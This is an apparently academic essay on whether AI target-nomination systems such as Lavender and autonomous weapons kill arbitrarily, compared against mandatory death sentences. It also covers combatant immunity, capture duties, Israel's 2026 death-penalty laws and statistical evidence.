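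Lieblich also notes that European data-protection law gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. He questions whether states that limit such decisions about their own citizens may impose them on foreigners. His question seems fair, although a state might answer that it is not usually at war with its own citizens.

Administrative law covers licenses and grants as well as penalties, so this argument, unlike Heyns's version, doesn't depend on comparing an attack to a punishment. Its drawback is that administrative law requires less than the capital rule.

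The English case that Lieblich cites, *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology* (1971), concerned grants for industrial investment. The ministry refused to pay them on any item that cost less than £25. A company that had spent millions on gas cylinders, at about £20 each, argued unsuccessfully that the ministry had fettered its discretion. The judges said an official may follow a policy precise enough to be called a rule, as long as he will listen to anyone with something new to say. In a capital case, the sentencer must consider any mitigating evidence the defendant offers, whether or not it is new.

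The duty also binds officials rather than legislatures. If Parliament had written the £25 limit into the statute, the ministry would have had no discretion to fetter. North Carolina's legislature made the death sentence mandatory for first-degree murder by statute, and it took a constitutional rule to overturn that law. Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument therefore works only if the law gives the attacker a choice about whether to kill.

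The argument is most persuasive where one side dominates the other, as Israel does in Gaza, and less persuasive where two armies face each other across a front line. Lieblich thinks commanders owe some discretion even to enemy troops, but whether they do depends on why the law allows anyone to kill those troops.

### When an officer approves the strike

For strikes that a human approves, the argument could go as follows:

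1. A state may not kill someone solely because of a decision it made in advance about everyone who meets certain criteria.
2. Software nominates people by criteria that programmers and commanders set in advance.
3. An officer who lacks the time, information or authority to judge a nomination makes no decision of his own about the person.
4. If such an officer approves a strike, the state kills someone solely because of the advance decision.
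5. The killing is therefore arbitrary, even if the person was a lawful target.

The new argument changes the premise about what happens just before the attack. Heyns could say that nobody considers the particular person because that is true of a fully autonomous weapon by definition. When an officer has to approve the strike, whether anyone considers that person depends on how officers use the software, so the new argument can't show that a program is wrong in itself.

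Replying to one of Heyns's opponents in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) reaches a similar view of what matters. She thinks it is a mistake to ask whether machines are better than humans, because most states plan to use the two together. Programmers build their assumptions into the software, and its output then influences what the officer decides. Bo believes the potential for error is even greater in systems like Lavender than in autonomous weapons, because systems like Lavender produce so many targets so fast.

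She also notes that an army could convert some of these systems into autonomous weapons by removing the human. This suggests a rough test of the premise about the officer. If the army removed the approval step and exactly the same people died, the officer had contributed nothing, unless the software was already right about everyone.

However, "judge a nomination" could mean that the officer must judge whether the man is really a fighter, or whether to kill him given that he is. Checking that he is a fighter protects people like the shopkeeper. But it can't explain why killing an actual fighter would be arbitrary, because the check would only have confirmed that he was one. To reach the conclusion about lawful targets, the argument needs an officer who is free to spare a fighter and considers doing so. That is much closer to what a capital jury does than to what armies usually ask of their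 officers.

### Soldiers under orders

Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, argues that soldiers lack the discretion that Lieblich and Benvenisti describe. Bassok relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who called orders exclusionary reasons. An order gives a soldier a reason to act and also a reason not to act on his own opinion of whether he should. A gunner ordered to shell a ridge is not supposed to decide for himself whether it is worth shelling. If killing because of someone else's earlier decision were arbitrary, most killing in war would be arbitrary, even without computers.

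The best answer is that someone who follows an order is carrying out a decision that another person made. An executioner has no discretion either, but that doesn't make the death sentence mandatory. The defect *Woodson* found was that nobody had the authority to consider whether James Woodson should die. We therefore have to look at the whole chain of command. If a commander orders an attack on the truck that Anton is driving to a launch site, the commander has considered Anton's truck. If the order is to attack every man who scores above 80, the commander has never considered Anton, and the officer who receives Anton's name has orders not to consider him either.

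Soldiers also keep some responsibility of their own. Many legal systems excuse a soldier who obeys an unlawful order, unless the order is manifestly unlawful. Bassok (2016), in *Missing in Action*, finds two tests for manifest unlawfulness in court decisions. One is whether the illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary understanding. The other is whether the order is so repulsive that a decent soldier would recoil from it.

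An Israeli court-martial gave the best-known statement of the test of repulsion in the 1950s. It wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying above it and that its unlawfulness is "piercing the eye and revolting the heart". The defendants were border policemen who had killed nearly fifty Arab citizens at Kafr Qasim in 1956. They had orders to shoot anyone who was outdoors after a curfew, and the victims were coming home from work, unaware of the curfew. Some officers in nearby villages had the same orders but let people through. The order was about as close as an order can get to a mandatory death sentence, and the men who had to carry it out were the ones who could see what was wrong with it.

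The tests can lead to different conclusions. From 2002 to 2005, Israeli soldiers sent Palestinian civilians to their neighbors' homes hundreds of times to tell suspected militants to come out. Military lawyers had approved the practice. A soldier who asked whether the order was obviously illegal would have had to conclude that it was not, but could well have felt that it was wrong when he watched an unarmed man walk up to a house that might be booby-trapped. Israel's Supreme Court eventually ruled the practice illegal.

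Bassok argues that this emotional reaction, rather than reasoning, distinguishes soldiers from machines, and worries that lawyers' approval and remote weapons are making it rarer. Nominations by software will probably make it rarer still, because a name and a score give an officer very little to recoil from. But revulsion does not prevent ordinary mistakes, since a clerk whom the software has wrongly marked as a fighter looks the same on the screen as a real fighter.

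### Torpedoes and rules of engagement

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor, rejects nearly all arguments of this kind. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he observes that autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules that people gave them and do not decide anything themselves, so when one kills, a human has decided to kill. This is right, but it doesn't answer Heyns, because a mandatory death sentence is also a human decision, made by legislators who knew nothing about the defendant.

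Heller's better objection is that militaries have long attacked whatever falls into a general class. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks any submarine within range when a helicopter drops it after a sonar contact. During the Cold War, the American CAPTOR mine waited in deep water and fired a torpedo at any submarine it identified as Soviet by sound. Artillery crews shell whole areas without knowing exactly who is there. Rules of engagement are also generic, since they may let soldiers attack any member of a hostile force. Heller says such weapons and tactics have been used for decades without ethical objection.

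Lieblich answers that a shell lands so soon after firing that the situation is unlikely to change, whereas an autonomous weapon might operate for a long period without new human decisions. This answer works for shells and probably for the Mark 46, but not for a mine that waits for its target. Lieblich is willing to say that land mines are objectionable for the same reason as autonomous weapons, and most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. But few people feel the same way about a mine that attacks only submarines.

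The criteria seem to matter more than the delay. Nearly everyone aboard a Soviet submarine was a combatant, and its sound was fairly direct evidence of what it was. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller argues that the law of war mostly relies on such simple distinctions. A soldier either wears a uniform or doesn't, and he has not surrendered until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. But nothing visible marked the men Lavender was used to find, and changing phones often doesn't identify a combatant as clearly as a uniform does.

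This distinction gives Anton some protection, but it accepts that armies may kill by category where the category is clear. Heyns cannot accept that, because he thinks generic killing by machine is arbitrary even when it is accurate. He could reply that long practice proves little, since every American state had mandatory death sentences in 1791. However, he also relies on the law of armed conflict to define "arbitrary", and what states have long done without protest is evidence of what that law allows. It therefore seems to me that Heller has the better argument about clearly identifiable combatants.

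Rules of engagement are easier to defend because they normally set out when a soldier may fire and leave the decision to him. The court in *British Oxygen* allowed the ministry a strict policy about cheap equipment as long as it considered exceptions, and an army can have a general policy about hostile forces on the same condition.

### The power to refuse

The most serious difference between the two cases seems to be that a mandatory sentence compels the judge, whereas a nomination by software doesn't compel anyone to attack. The law of war reinforces this difference because it permits attacks on legitimate targets without requiring them, as Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) emphasize in *Programmed to Obey*. They regard the human capacity to refrain from a lawful attack as central to the regulation of warfare.

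Heyns similarly argues that an attack in war must pass two barriers: it must be lawful, and a human being must think it warranted. His example is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. Stigler could have earned a medal by shooting it down, but he escorted it to safety. Heller is more skeptical of such mercy, arguing that sparing people whom the law allows soldiers to kill can make war less humane. For example, a bomber crew that is spared may go on to fly more missions.

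The law leaves the attacking side as a whole free to spare a target, however, and a commander can take that freedom away from everyone below him. The officer with Anton's file is then no longer free to spare him, even though the state still is. For the officers who had to treat Lavender's nominations almost as orders, a nomination was much more like a death sentence.

Even a real power to refuse may not be enough. Governments could pardon prisoners under mandatory death sentences, but Alston did not accept that power as a substitute for a judge's decision. An officer who may reject a nomination but almost never looks into one is like a governor who leaves clemency petitions unread. Brett Kavanaugh's opinion in *Jones v. Mississippi* treated discretion as sufficient, but the judge in that case had at least held a hearing.

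### How much soldiers think before they kill

Heller's remaining objection is that critics compare machines with idealized soldiers. If killing without deliberation is arbitrary, then human soldiers often kill arbitrarily too, because very few people in a firefight contemplate the meaning of taking a life. Most are trying to survive. Distance doesn't necessarily make them more thoughtful. One drone pilot described remote combat as "like a video game", and Heller cites studies in which drone operators had far lower rates of post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat. A low rate of trauma is weak evidence of thoughtlessness, though, since drone operators are also in much less danger. Heller also lists many human biases and physical limits, including stereotyping, stress and lack of sleep.

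The Capital Jury Project found that jurors often fall short as well, but American courts did not treat this as a reason to bring back mandatory death sentences. Asaro similarly argues that the allowances we make for people under extreme stress in war should not become our standard for how to decide. Heller's evidence about firefights is also less relevant to a target list, which officers work through in an office. The Israeli army's older incrimination process suggests that its officers could deliberate when they had the time and instructions to do so.

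Heller would ask whether the deliberation saves anyone. He supports autonomous weapons only where they comply with the law at least as well as soldiers, and thinks the state that wants to use them must show that they do. If they meet that test and would kill fewer civilians, he thinks it is wrong to reject them on principle. Heyns accepts that a ban might lead to more deaths and compares it to the ban on torture, which we keep even if torture might sometimes save people. His position is consistent, but it would be hard to defend to the family of a civilian whom a more accurate machine would have spared.

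Heller applies the same reasoning to software that nominates targets. Bo had warned that such software can hamper an officer's freedom by shaping his choices. Heller replies that if it helps the officer identify targets more accurately, "enable" would be a better word than "hamper". He argues that trusting a machine too much does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that when it is right, people may do harm by trusting it too little. He concludes that we want humans in the loop if we can't trust the machine and out of it if we can.

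Heller is right that this is partly an empirical question, but it is hard to find out which situation we are in. Bo points out that an accuracy rate comes from a sample and may not hold in new circumstances, and that armies lack good statistics on human targeting errors to compare it with. Lavender's 90 percent accuracy rate had both problems. To learn whether the software is still reliable, somebody has to keep checking its nominations against independent evidence, which is a large part of the work Heller hopes to save.

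Human judgment also conflicts less with protecting civilians when an officer can reject nominations but can't add any. Suppose the software nominates 95 fighters and five civilians, and an officer rejects 20 of the 100 at random. On average she spares 19 fighters and one civilian. Her choices are no better than chance, but she has not approved a strike on anyone the software didn't nominate. Her mistakes could still lead to civilian deaths if the fighters she spares go on to kill civilians, or if her superiors lower the threshold for nomination to replace the targets she rejected.

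## Why the law of war allows killing by category

After an American jury finds a defendant eligible for death, it must still decide whether he should die, a step called selection. For combatants, the law of armed conflict has only the eligibility step. Once an officer has established that a man is an enemy soldier and is not *hors de combat*, the officer has no further question to answer about him. The officer must consider any civilians nearby and will probably ask whether the attack is worth the ammunition, but neither question concerns the soldier himself.

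The law of armed conflict deliberately leaves out the selection step, which is a serious problem for anyone who argues from *Woodson*, because North Carolina's law was unconstitutional for omitting that step. If there is a good reason for the omission in war, an officer who approves a strike on every correctly identified fighter without thinking has not denied those fighters anything they were owed. The analogy would then support protection only for people whom the software has misidentified.

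### How a soldier differs from a prisoner

A death sentence punishes someone for what he did, whereas an attack is meant to stop an enemy from fighting. The law strictly separates the two. An army may kill an enemy soldier in his bunk even if he has never fired a shot, but it may not punish a captured soldier for killing twenty of its men in lawful combat, a protection known as combatant immunity. Much of what a capital jury hears is therefore irrelevant to an attack. Evidence that a man was beaten as a child, for example, may reduce his guilt for a murder but doesn't change the danger he poses as a soldier.

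If soldiers may be attacked because they are dangerous, not because they are guilty, the law has good reason to ignore mitigating evidence about guilt, but less reason to ignore the individual, because people also differ in how dangerous they are. Texas jurors in capital cases had to decide whether the particular defendant, not murderers in general, would probably commit more violence. One might expect the law of war to require attackers to judge how dangerous a particular soldier is, but it doesn't.

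Custody may explain more of the difference between executing a murderer and killing a soldier. A prison can hold a murderer for life, so the state rarely needs to kill him to protect anyone. An army usually can't hold a soldier who is still armed and free, and its own troops may die if they try to capture him. This explains why the law protects soldiers once they are prisoners, but not how it treats soldiers who are helpless and still at large.

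Under Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, wounds or sickness put a soldier *hors de combat* only if they leave him unconscious or otherwise "incapable of defending himself". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends autonomous weapons, quotes this phrase. A sleeping soldier can't defend himself either, but he remains a lawful target because sleep is neither a wound nor a sickness and he will wake up able to fight.

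Protection also depends on what the attacker can see. The Protocol protects people who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, and according to the article, infantrymen clearing a trench can recognize such people much more easily than a helicopter crew can. An infantryman may have to spare a badly wounded man whom the crew could lawfully shoot.

Soldiers, unlike condemned prisoners, may also kill in return. The law permits each side's soldiers to kill the other's, and arguably they become targets in exchange for that permission. The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that this justification starts to fail when one side can kill without any danger to itself, as a drone crew can.

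The reciprocity argument has a bigger gap, because fighters in non-state armed groups can be attacked like soldiers but never receive a soldier's license to fight. Governments regard them as criminals for fighting at all. After October 7, the Israeli army treated every member of Hamas's military wing as someone it could kill at home in his sleep, and Israel could also prosecute a captured member for having shot at a soldier. Armies also most need software like Lavender to identify fighters of this kind, because they wear no uniform.

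Defenders of killing by category also emphasize that armies act collectively. A gunner depends on drivers, mechanics and radio operators, so asking how dangerous any of them would be alone is somewhat artificial. In *The Difference Uniforms Make* (2005), the philosopher Christopher Kutz attributes soldiers' special position to this collective action.

But criminals act in groups too. James Woodson and Sandra Lockett both waited in cars while other people carried out the robberies. The Supreme Court allowed each of them to be held guilty of a killing by somebody else, but it required the sentencer to consider what each defendant had personally done. Collective action alone therefore can't justify leaving out the selection step. A defender of the law of armed conflict has to add that the enemy army is still fighting, which brings the argument back to danger.

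### A conscript, a cook and a retreating unit

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer assumes that everyone starts out immune from attack. He argues that soldiers lose that immunity by becoming dangerous to other people, even if they were conscripted and had little choice. Soldiers on both sides lose their immunity equally, because they are not to blame for their governments' decision to fight. Walzer calls this the moral equality of soldiers.

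In *Killing in War* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects the idea that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill. A police officer who draws a gun on a murderer is dangerous to the murderer, but the murderer has no right to shoot the officer. McMahan concludes that people become liable to attack when they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, not merely when they are dangerous. Soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are therefore usually liable, and those who resist them by legitimate means are not. Ignorance, duress and youth can reduce a soldier's responsibility, though McMahan thinks they seldom remove it. Defense lawyers present much the same facts to juries in capital cases as mitigation.

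Suppose a nineteen-year-old conscript is asleep in a barracks 30 kilometers behind the front. Outside war, nobody may shoot a sleeping man on the grounds that he will probably attack next week. Walzer's account can justify killing the conscript only if "dangerous" describes a role he holds day and night rather than what he is doing. McMahan's answer depends on the war. If a foreign army has invaded the conscript's country, he has done nothing to make himself liable, and the invaders wrong him by killing him. If his own country is the invader, he may be liable, but he joined under threat of prison and has heard only his government's version of events, which gives his enemies some reason to take extra risks to spare him. The law of armed conflict lets his enemies kill him in both cases.

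An army cook is a harder case for Walzer. He thinks an army may attack workers in a munitions factory but not the people who produce its enemy's food, because soldiers need weapons to fight but need food because they are human. The cook also makes food, so judged by his work, he should be as safe from attack as a farmer. The usual reply is that he has a rifle and some training, and a commander can order him to use them. American commanders did send cooks and clerks to the front line in the Ardennes in December 1944. But some cooks will never fight, and the law allows the enemy to kill them too.

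McMahan's account has trouble separating the cook from civilians. A cook in an unjust war bears a little responsibility for it, but so do many people who voted for it or pay for it. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to attack, many civilians are liable too. If liability requires a great deal of responsibility, many soldiers on the unjust side are not liable, and even a just war becomes very difficult to fight. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls this the responsibility dilemma.

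A retreating unit fits Walzer's account well if it is withdrawing to regroup, since the soldiers who let it go may have to fight it again the next week. It fits less well if the army has collapsed. In February 1991, American aircraft destroyed long columns of Iraqi vehicles leaving Kuwait on what became known as the Highway of Death. The Pentagon held that soldiers who retreat without surrendering are still lawful targets. Some of the Iraqi units could have fought again, although many of the men on the road were probably trying to get home. On McMahan's account, an unjust army that withdraws is doing at least part of what it ought to do, so killing its soldiers requires a further reason, such as preventing their return.

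Neither Walzer's reasons nor McMahan's match the law's category exactly. On Walzer's account, membership in an army is a rough sign of danger, and on McMahan's it is at best a rough sign of responsibility. A uniform can mislead about danger, much as a murder conviction can mislead about what the convicted person deserves. Alston's warning that legal definitions inevitably cover too many people would then apply to soldiers too, though the overlooked facts would be about danger rather than character.

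There are good practical reasons to keep the rough category. An artillery crew rarely knows whether the men in a trench are riflemen or cooks. If the law protected cooks, commanders would have a motive to assign their best troops as cooks. McMahan himself accepts that for now the law should treat soldiers on both sides alike. If the law applied his moral theory directly, every government would say that its own cause was just, and no court could settle the matter in time.

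However, these reasons depend partly on ignorance. An officer who aims at map coordinates may not know who is there, but an intelligence unit that has followed one man's phone for six months may know that he works in a kitchen and has never been near the front. As an army's surveillance improves, it can rely less on ignorance to justify treating everyone in the category alike.

### The same soldier after capture

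Suppose a patrol wakes the conscript and takes him prisoner. Any of its members could lawfully have shot him through the window an hour earlier, but now they may not kill him unless he attacks them or they have no other way to stop him from escaping. The Third Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty on prisoners of war, treats firing at an escaping prisoner as an extreme measure and requires a warning first. An attacker owes no such warning to the retreating unit, although its soldiers may also be running back to rejoin their army.

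Captors can execute a prisoner of war only for a crime, and combatant immunity means that ordinary fighting does not count as one. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention*, the treaty does not forbid death sentences for such prisoners but strictly limits them. A state that has renounced the death penalty can't use the treaty to bring it back for prisoners. The court must be independent and impartial. The prisoner can appeal on the same terms as the captor's own soldiers and has a right to a qualified lawyer, who gets at least two weeks to prepare.

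Three articles deal with the sentence:

- Article 87 requires the court to consider "to the widest extent possible" that the prisoner owes the captor no allegiance and is in its hands through no choice of his own. It frees the court to go below any minimum penalty.
- Article 100 forbids a death sentence unless somebody has specifically drawn the court's attention to those two facts. Captors must also tell prisoners which crimes carry the death penalty, and may not add to the list later without the agreement of the prisoners' own country.
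- Article 101 delays the execution for at least six months after the Protecting Power, a neutral state that looks after the prisoners' interests, receives the details of the case.

Only Article 87 lifts minimum penalties, but that is enough to stop a death sentence from being mandatory. If North Carolina's statute had applied to a prisoner of war, the court could still have imposed a lesser sentence. The Convention therefore gave enemy prisoners part of the *Woodson* rule 27 years before the Supreme Court gave it to American defendants.

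Article 87 allows individualized consideration but does not require it. The two facts that a court must consider are true of nearly every foreign prisoner of war, so a judge could weigh both without learning anything about the individual defendant. A broader duty in Article 83 may help. It requires captors to show "the greatest leniency" when choosing between disciplinary and criminal proceedings, and *The obligation to exercise “leniency” in penal and disciplinary measures* (2022) explores using that duty to interpret the Convention's other rules on punishment.

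Once the patrol woke the conscript, he could no longer fight and his enemies had somewhere to hold him, but his past and character were the same. Custody therefore seems to explain better than any other difference between soldiers and prisoners why soldiers can be killed without a selection step. If so, the reason for omitting that step is weakest when a soldier is still free but his enemies could easily capture him.

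### Israel's new death-penalty laws

The Convention usually doesn't protect fighters in non-state groups, because it mainly covers state armed forces and militias that meet certain conditions. Israel passed two laws in 2026 that let its courts sentence such fighters to death, and supporters and critics disagree about how much discretion the laws leave judges.

Israel had executed only two people before its parliament, the Knesset, passed the Death Penalty for Terrorists Law on March 30 by 62 votes to 48. One was Adolf Eichmann, and the other was Meir Tobianski, an army officer whom the state cleared of treason after his death (Krämer, 2026, *An in-depth look at Israel's new death penalty law*). Israeli military courts had occasionally imposed death sentences for terrorism, but appeals always ended in life imprisonment. In May, the Knesset passed a separate law for suspects in the October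 7 attack by 93 votes to none (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Israel names former chief military prosecutor to lead October 7 massacre trials*).

| Court | Defendants | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| West Bank military courts | Palestinians who kill intentionally in an act of terrorism | Death, unless the judges record special reasons for life imprisonment |
| Civilian courts in Israel | Anyone who kills intentionally to negate the existence of the state | Death or life imprisonment |
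| October 7 tribunal | More than 400 suspects in the 2023 attack | Death possible |

The rule for the West Bank is the closest to a mandatory sentence. In Adalah's unofficial translation, *Death Penalty for Terrorists Law, 5786–2026* (2026), the court must sentence the defendant to death, "and this punishment only", but may choose life imprisonment if it finds "special circumstances" and records its reasons. The judges need not be unanimous, and the prosecutor need not ask for death. The military commander can't pardon the prisoner or reduce the sentence. The prison service must carry it out within 90 days of the final judgment, although the prime minister can ask the court for delays totaling up to 180 days. Israeli citizens and residents are exempt.

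Observers describe this rule differently. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Israel passes mandatory death penalty for Palestinians convicted of terrorism* calls the sentence mandatory and the exceptions very narrow. Human Rights Watch's *Israel discriminatory death penalty bill passes* (2026) says that the law limits judges' discretion and does not specify the exceptional cases. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel's *The New Israeli Death Penalty Regime* (2026) calls it "quasi-mandatory". That term seems the most accurate, because a judge who believes that a defendant should live has a legal way to spare him, which Woodson's judge did not have.

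How much that matters will depend on what judges accept as special circumstances. Texas's law survived in 1976 because the state's courts had read a narrow question broadly, and Ohio's failed because its list of exceptions was too short. Israel's law has no list, so military judges could accept youth, duress, a minor role, or almost nothing. Even if they read the law generously, the defendant must still overcome a presumption of death, which a defendant in an American federal case does not face.

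The military order that brought the law into force in the West Bank on May 17 also uses membership as evidence. The killer must have acted to negate either Israel's existence or the military commander's authority. According to the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which is challenging the law in court, the order presumes one of these purposes if he used a weapon or belonged to an "unlawful association". A prosecutor still has to prove an intentional killing, but the court can infer the defendant's purpose from the group he belongs to. This is closer to how armies identify targets than to how capital courts normally prove a case.

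Israel's new death penalty law is in force, although no court has yet sentenced anyone under it. Military prosecutors filed the first indictment on November 30 against Qadri Samara, a 37-year-old Palestinian whom they accuse of fatally shooting Netanel Chkroun at a West Bank spring. Adalah, a legal center for Palestinian citizens of Israel, and its fellow petitioners responded that the threat of execution affects a defendant long before the verdict and could even lead him to confess falsely, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Adalah petitions High Court to stop prosecution under death penalty law*. A judge refused to suspend the law immediately but gave the government 14 days to respond. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court leaves Israel’s new death penalty framework in force for now* reports that the full challenge will be heard on January 17, 2027.

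The petitioners have a strong argument about procedure. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians under occupation, gives everyone sentenced to death the right to ask for a pardon or reprieve and normally requires a six-month wait before an execution. Israel has long disputed that the convention formally applies to the West Bank, but Krämer notes that even a Knesset legal adviser warned that the lack of a pardon contradicted international conventions.

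Even under laws as harsh as these, capturing the October 7 suspects greatly changed what Israel must do before it can kill them. Many of them allegedly belonged to the Nukhba, Hamas's commando force. The army could have killed a Nukhba member in Gaza for his membership alone, without having to prove that he had entered Israel or hurt anyone. Once he is in prison, the state must charge him with particular crimes before it can execute him. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel objects that the tribunal may depart from the normal rules of evidence and try many defendants on one indictment. These would be real defects, but they concern a trial, which the army does not have to hold before an attack.

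### Should soldiers capture when they can?

If custody explains why prisoners get more protection, it matters whether soldiers have to take prisoners when they could. The Red Cross committee tried to answer this in 2009 in Part IX of its guidance on direct participation in hostilities. Under Part IX, attackers should use no more force against a lawful target than they actually need for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. Its best-known example is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and phones in targets for an attacking air force. He is taking a direct part in hostilities, but if his enemies firmly control the area, they may be able to arrest him without extra danger to anyone. In that case, under the guidance, they could not simply kill him.

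W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer who had attended the committee's expert meetings, subtitled his response "no mandate, no expertise, and legally incorrect". He objected that the experts had met to define direct participation, not to limit the force soldiers may use against lawful targets. He also thought Part IX imposed police standards on soldiers. Police officers expect to arrest people and use force when that fails, whereas infantrymen who pause to consider an arrest may die.

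The committee had partly anticipated this. It accepted that Part IX would add little to the existing rules in a large battle and would matter mainly where an army already controlled the area, as an occupier does. Israel's Supreme Court had taken a similar position in a 2006 ruling on a petition from the anti-torture committee that is now challenging the death-penalty law. As Lieblich summarizes the ruling, soldiers must arrest civilians who take part in hostilities, and may kill them only if arrest is impossible.

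That ruling protects only civilians who fight, but the law professor Ryan Goodman extended the idea to soldiers in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013). He argued that the treaties already forbid soldiers to kill enemies whom they could just as safely capture. This conclusion can follow from reading military necessity narrowly, so that a killing with no military purpose is unlawful, or from reading *hors de combat* broadly enough to cover a defenseless soldier who has not formally surrendered. Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, replied that existing law contains no general duty to capture.

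Schmitt and Parks seem to have the better reading of the law as armies now apply it in open combat. No treaty explicitly states a duty to capture enemy soldiers, and there is little sign that states accept one. Goodman's argument for such a duty is strongest when a soldier is alone, unarmed and surrounded. But a soldier in that position is already nearly in the enemy's power, so the duty would save few people.

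In *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (2010), Gabriella Blum, a law professor and former Israeli military lawyer, proposed two changes to the law. Attackers would have to consider the threat an enemy soldier poses as well as his status, and spare those who pose no real threat. They would also have to capture or disable soldiers instead of killing them when feasible.

Blum's threat test would probably protect the cook, at least if his enemies knew he was a cook. It would be less likely to protect the retreating unit, since soldiers who get away can fight again. The sleeping conscript might have to rely on Blum's preference for capture, which would help him only if a patrol could reach his barracks. A drone crew can never capture anyone, so a commander could avoid the duty to capture by sending an aircraft, unless the law also required him to consider sending troops, who might die in the attempt.

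Blum's proposal nevertheless fits AI-nominated targets better than it fits a battle. Officers working through a list of names usually have more information about each person than a rifleman has, and they are not under fire. They could record why each man is dangerous and why nobody can arrest him. Often the real reason nobody can arrest him would be that the army does not control the area where he lives. Israeli forces routinely arrest suspected militants in the West Bank, but Abraham's sources described bombing similar men in Gaza. This difference largely reflects the army's control of the territory and may not reflect the men's conduct.

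This would be a selection step, but a very different one from that in capital sentencing. An officer who followed Blum's rules would ask what the man can do and whether the army has another way to stop him. She would consider how he grew up or whether he supports two sisters only if those facts somehow showed that he was harmless.

### Permission to kill and discretion to refuse

Lieblich argues that some discretion is necessary even in a desert or at sea, where only combatants are present. A defender of autonomous weapons might say that soldiers are targetable because of their status, so killing them requires no discretion. Lieblich accepts that lawyers have traditionally read the law this way, but he argues that the usual moral justification for killing soldiers is that they are presumed to be threatening. If threat matters at all, even as a strong presumption, then a "kernel of discretion"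 must remain. For example, attackers have to decide whether a particular soldier is *hors de combat*.

The example supports less than he needs. Whether a soldier is *hors de combat* is part of eligibility, because it determines whether the enemy may lawfully attack him. Someone could answer that question perfectly and still have no discretion over whether to kill eligible soldiers. Answering it may not even require much judgment. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that machines can already reliably recognize the usual gestures of surrender. Badly wounded soldiers are a harder case because an attacker has to judge whether they can still fight.

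Lieblich also moves too quickly from the reason for a rule to the way people should apply it. The Supreme Court exempted everyone under 18 from execution because young people are generally less mature, but a judge who applies the exemption does not ask whether a particular 17-year-old is immature. Legislators often use a fixed line so that nobody has to consider the reason for it in every case. The law of armed conflict could likewise rest on the danger that soldiers pose without requiring commanders to assess how dangerous each soldier is.

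But the comparison with the age exemption also supports Lieblich's argument. American courts tolerate that rough line because its mistakes spare people, whereas a conclusive presumption that every soldier is a threat allows soldiers who pose no threat to be killed. Defenders of the presumption have to show that a more exact rule would be unworkable or would get too many of the attacking side's soldiers killed. They can often show this for a battle, but less often for an attack on a man whom an intelligence unit has watched for months.

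In *Programmed to Obey*, Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky base their argument on the attacker's freedom to spare a lawful target, not on how dangerous soldiers are. Their objection to autonomous weapons would therefore apply even if machines obeyed the law more faithfully than soldiers. They also ask how far the objection extends to other military AI, which is less clear because a human may still approve the attack.

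Their argument is a reason for an army not to order its officers to approve everything that software proposes, but it doesn't give the person on the list a right to anyone's consideration. In a capital case, a sentencer who refuses to consider mitigating evidence breaks the law, and an appeals court can overturn the sentence. A commander doesn't break the law by never considering whether to spare an enemy soldier.

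Human rights law might supply the missing duty. But the UN Human Rights Committee, on which Shany served from 2013 to 2020, said in its 2018 general comment on the right to life that mandatory death sentences are arbitrary and that killing in accordance with the law of armed conflict is, in general, not arbitrary. The Committee thus considered both kinds of killing in the same document and did not apply the rule for one to the other. "In general" leaves room for exceptions, but anyone who thinks killing a sleeping conscript should be one still has to argue for it.

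The freedom to refrain also protects people very unevenly. Walzer discusses several soldiers who could not bring themselves to shoot an enemy who suddenly looked like an ordinary man. The poet Robert Graves, while sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath behind the lines. Graves disliked the idea of killing a naked man, so he handed his rifle to the sergeant beside him, who shot the German. Graves's freedom to refuse did not protect the German, because the sergeant was equally free to fire. An army that wants its officers to consider sparing such men would have to order every officer who handles the file to do so, and prohibit reassigning a killing that one of them has refused.

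## Scores, cut-offs and evidence about one person

Even if an army may kill every enemy fighter, it still has to establish that a particular man is one. A uniform is usually enough. For Anton, the driver with a score of 83, the officer has a number that software worked out from other people's habits. Some critics would say that such a number is not evidence about Anton, however accurate the software is. If they are right, a better classifier won't help, and the officer has to find another kind of evidence. Otherwise, the decision depends on how often men with his score turn out to be fighters.

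### The gatecrasher and the prison yard

Lawyers and philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly using two invented cases. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, credits the gatecrasher case to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. In the version in *Statistical evidence and individual litigants*, a football club sold 100 tickets but counted 1,000 spectators. The club sues one of them, Hatter, for getting in without paying. Nobody saw him climb a fence, and the club's only evidence is that 90% of the spectators didn't pay. A civil claim normally has to be only more likely true than not, and 90% is far above that. Yet it seems wrong to make Hatter pay. If this evidence is enough to win against him, the club could also win against each of the other 999 spectators, including those who bought tickets.

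Bolinger's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* compares two versions of the prison-yard case. In one, 95 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard. The other five stand against the wall, but the security footage is too grainy to identify them. Prosecutors charge Alex because he was in the yard, which makes him 95% likely to be guilty. In the other version, only one prisoner attacks the guard, and a witness who is right 85% of the time says it was Alex. The testimony seems to be enough to convict Alex and the footage doesn't, although the footage makes his guilt more probable.

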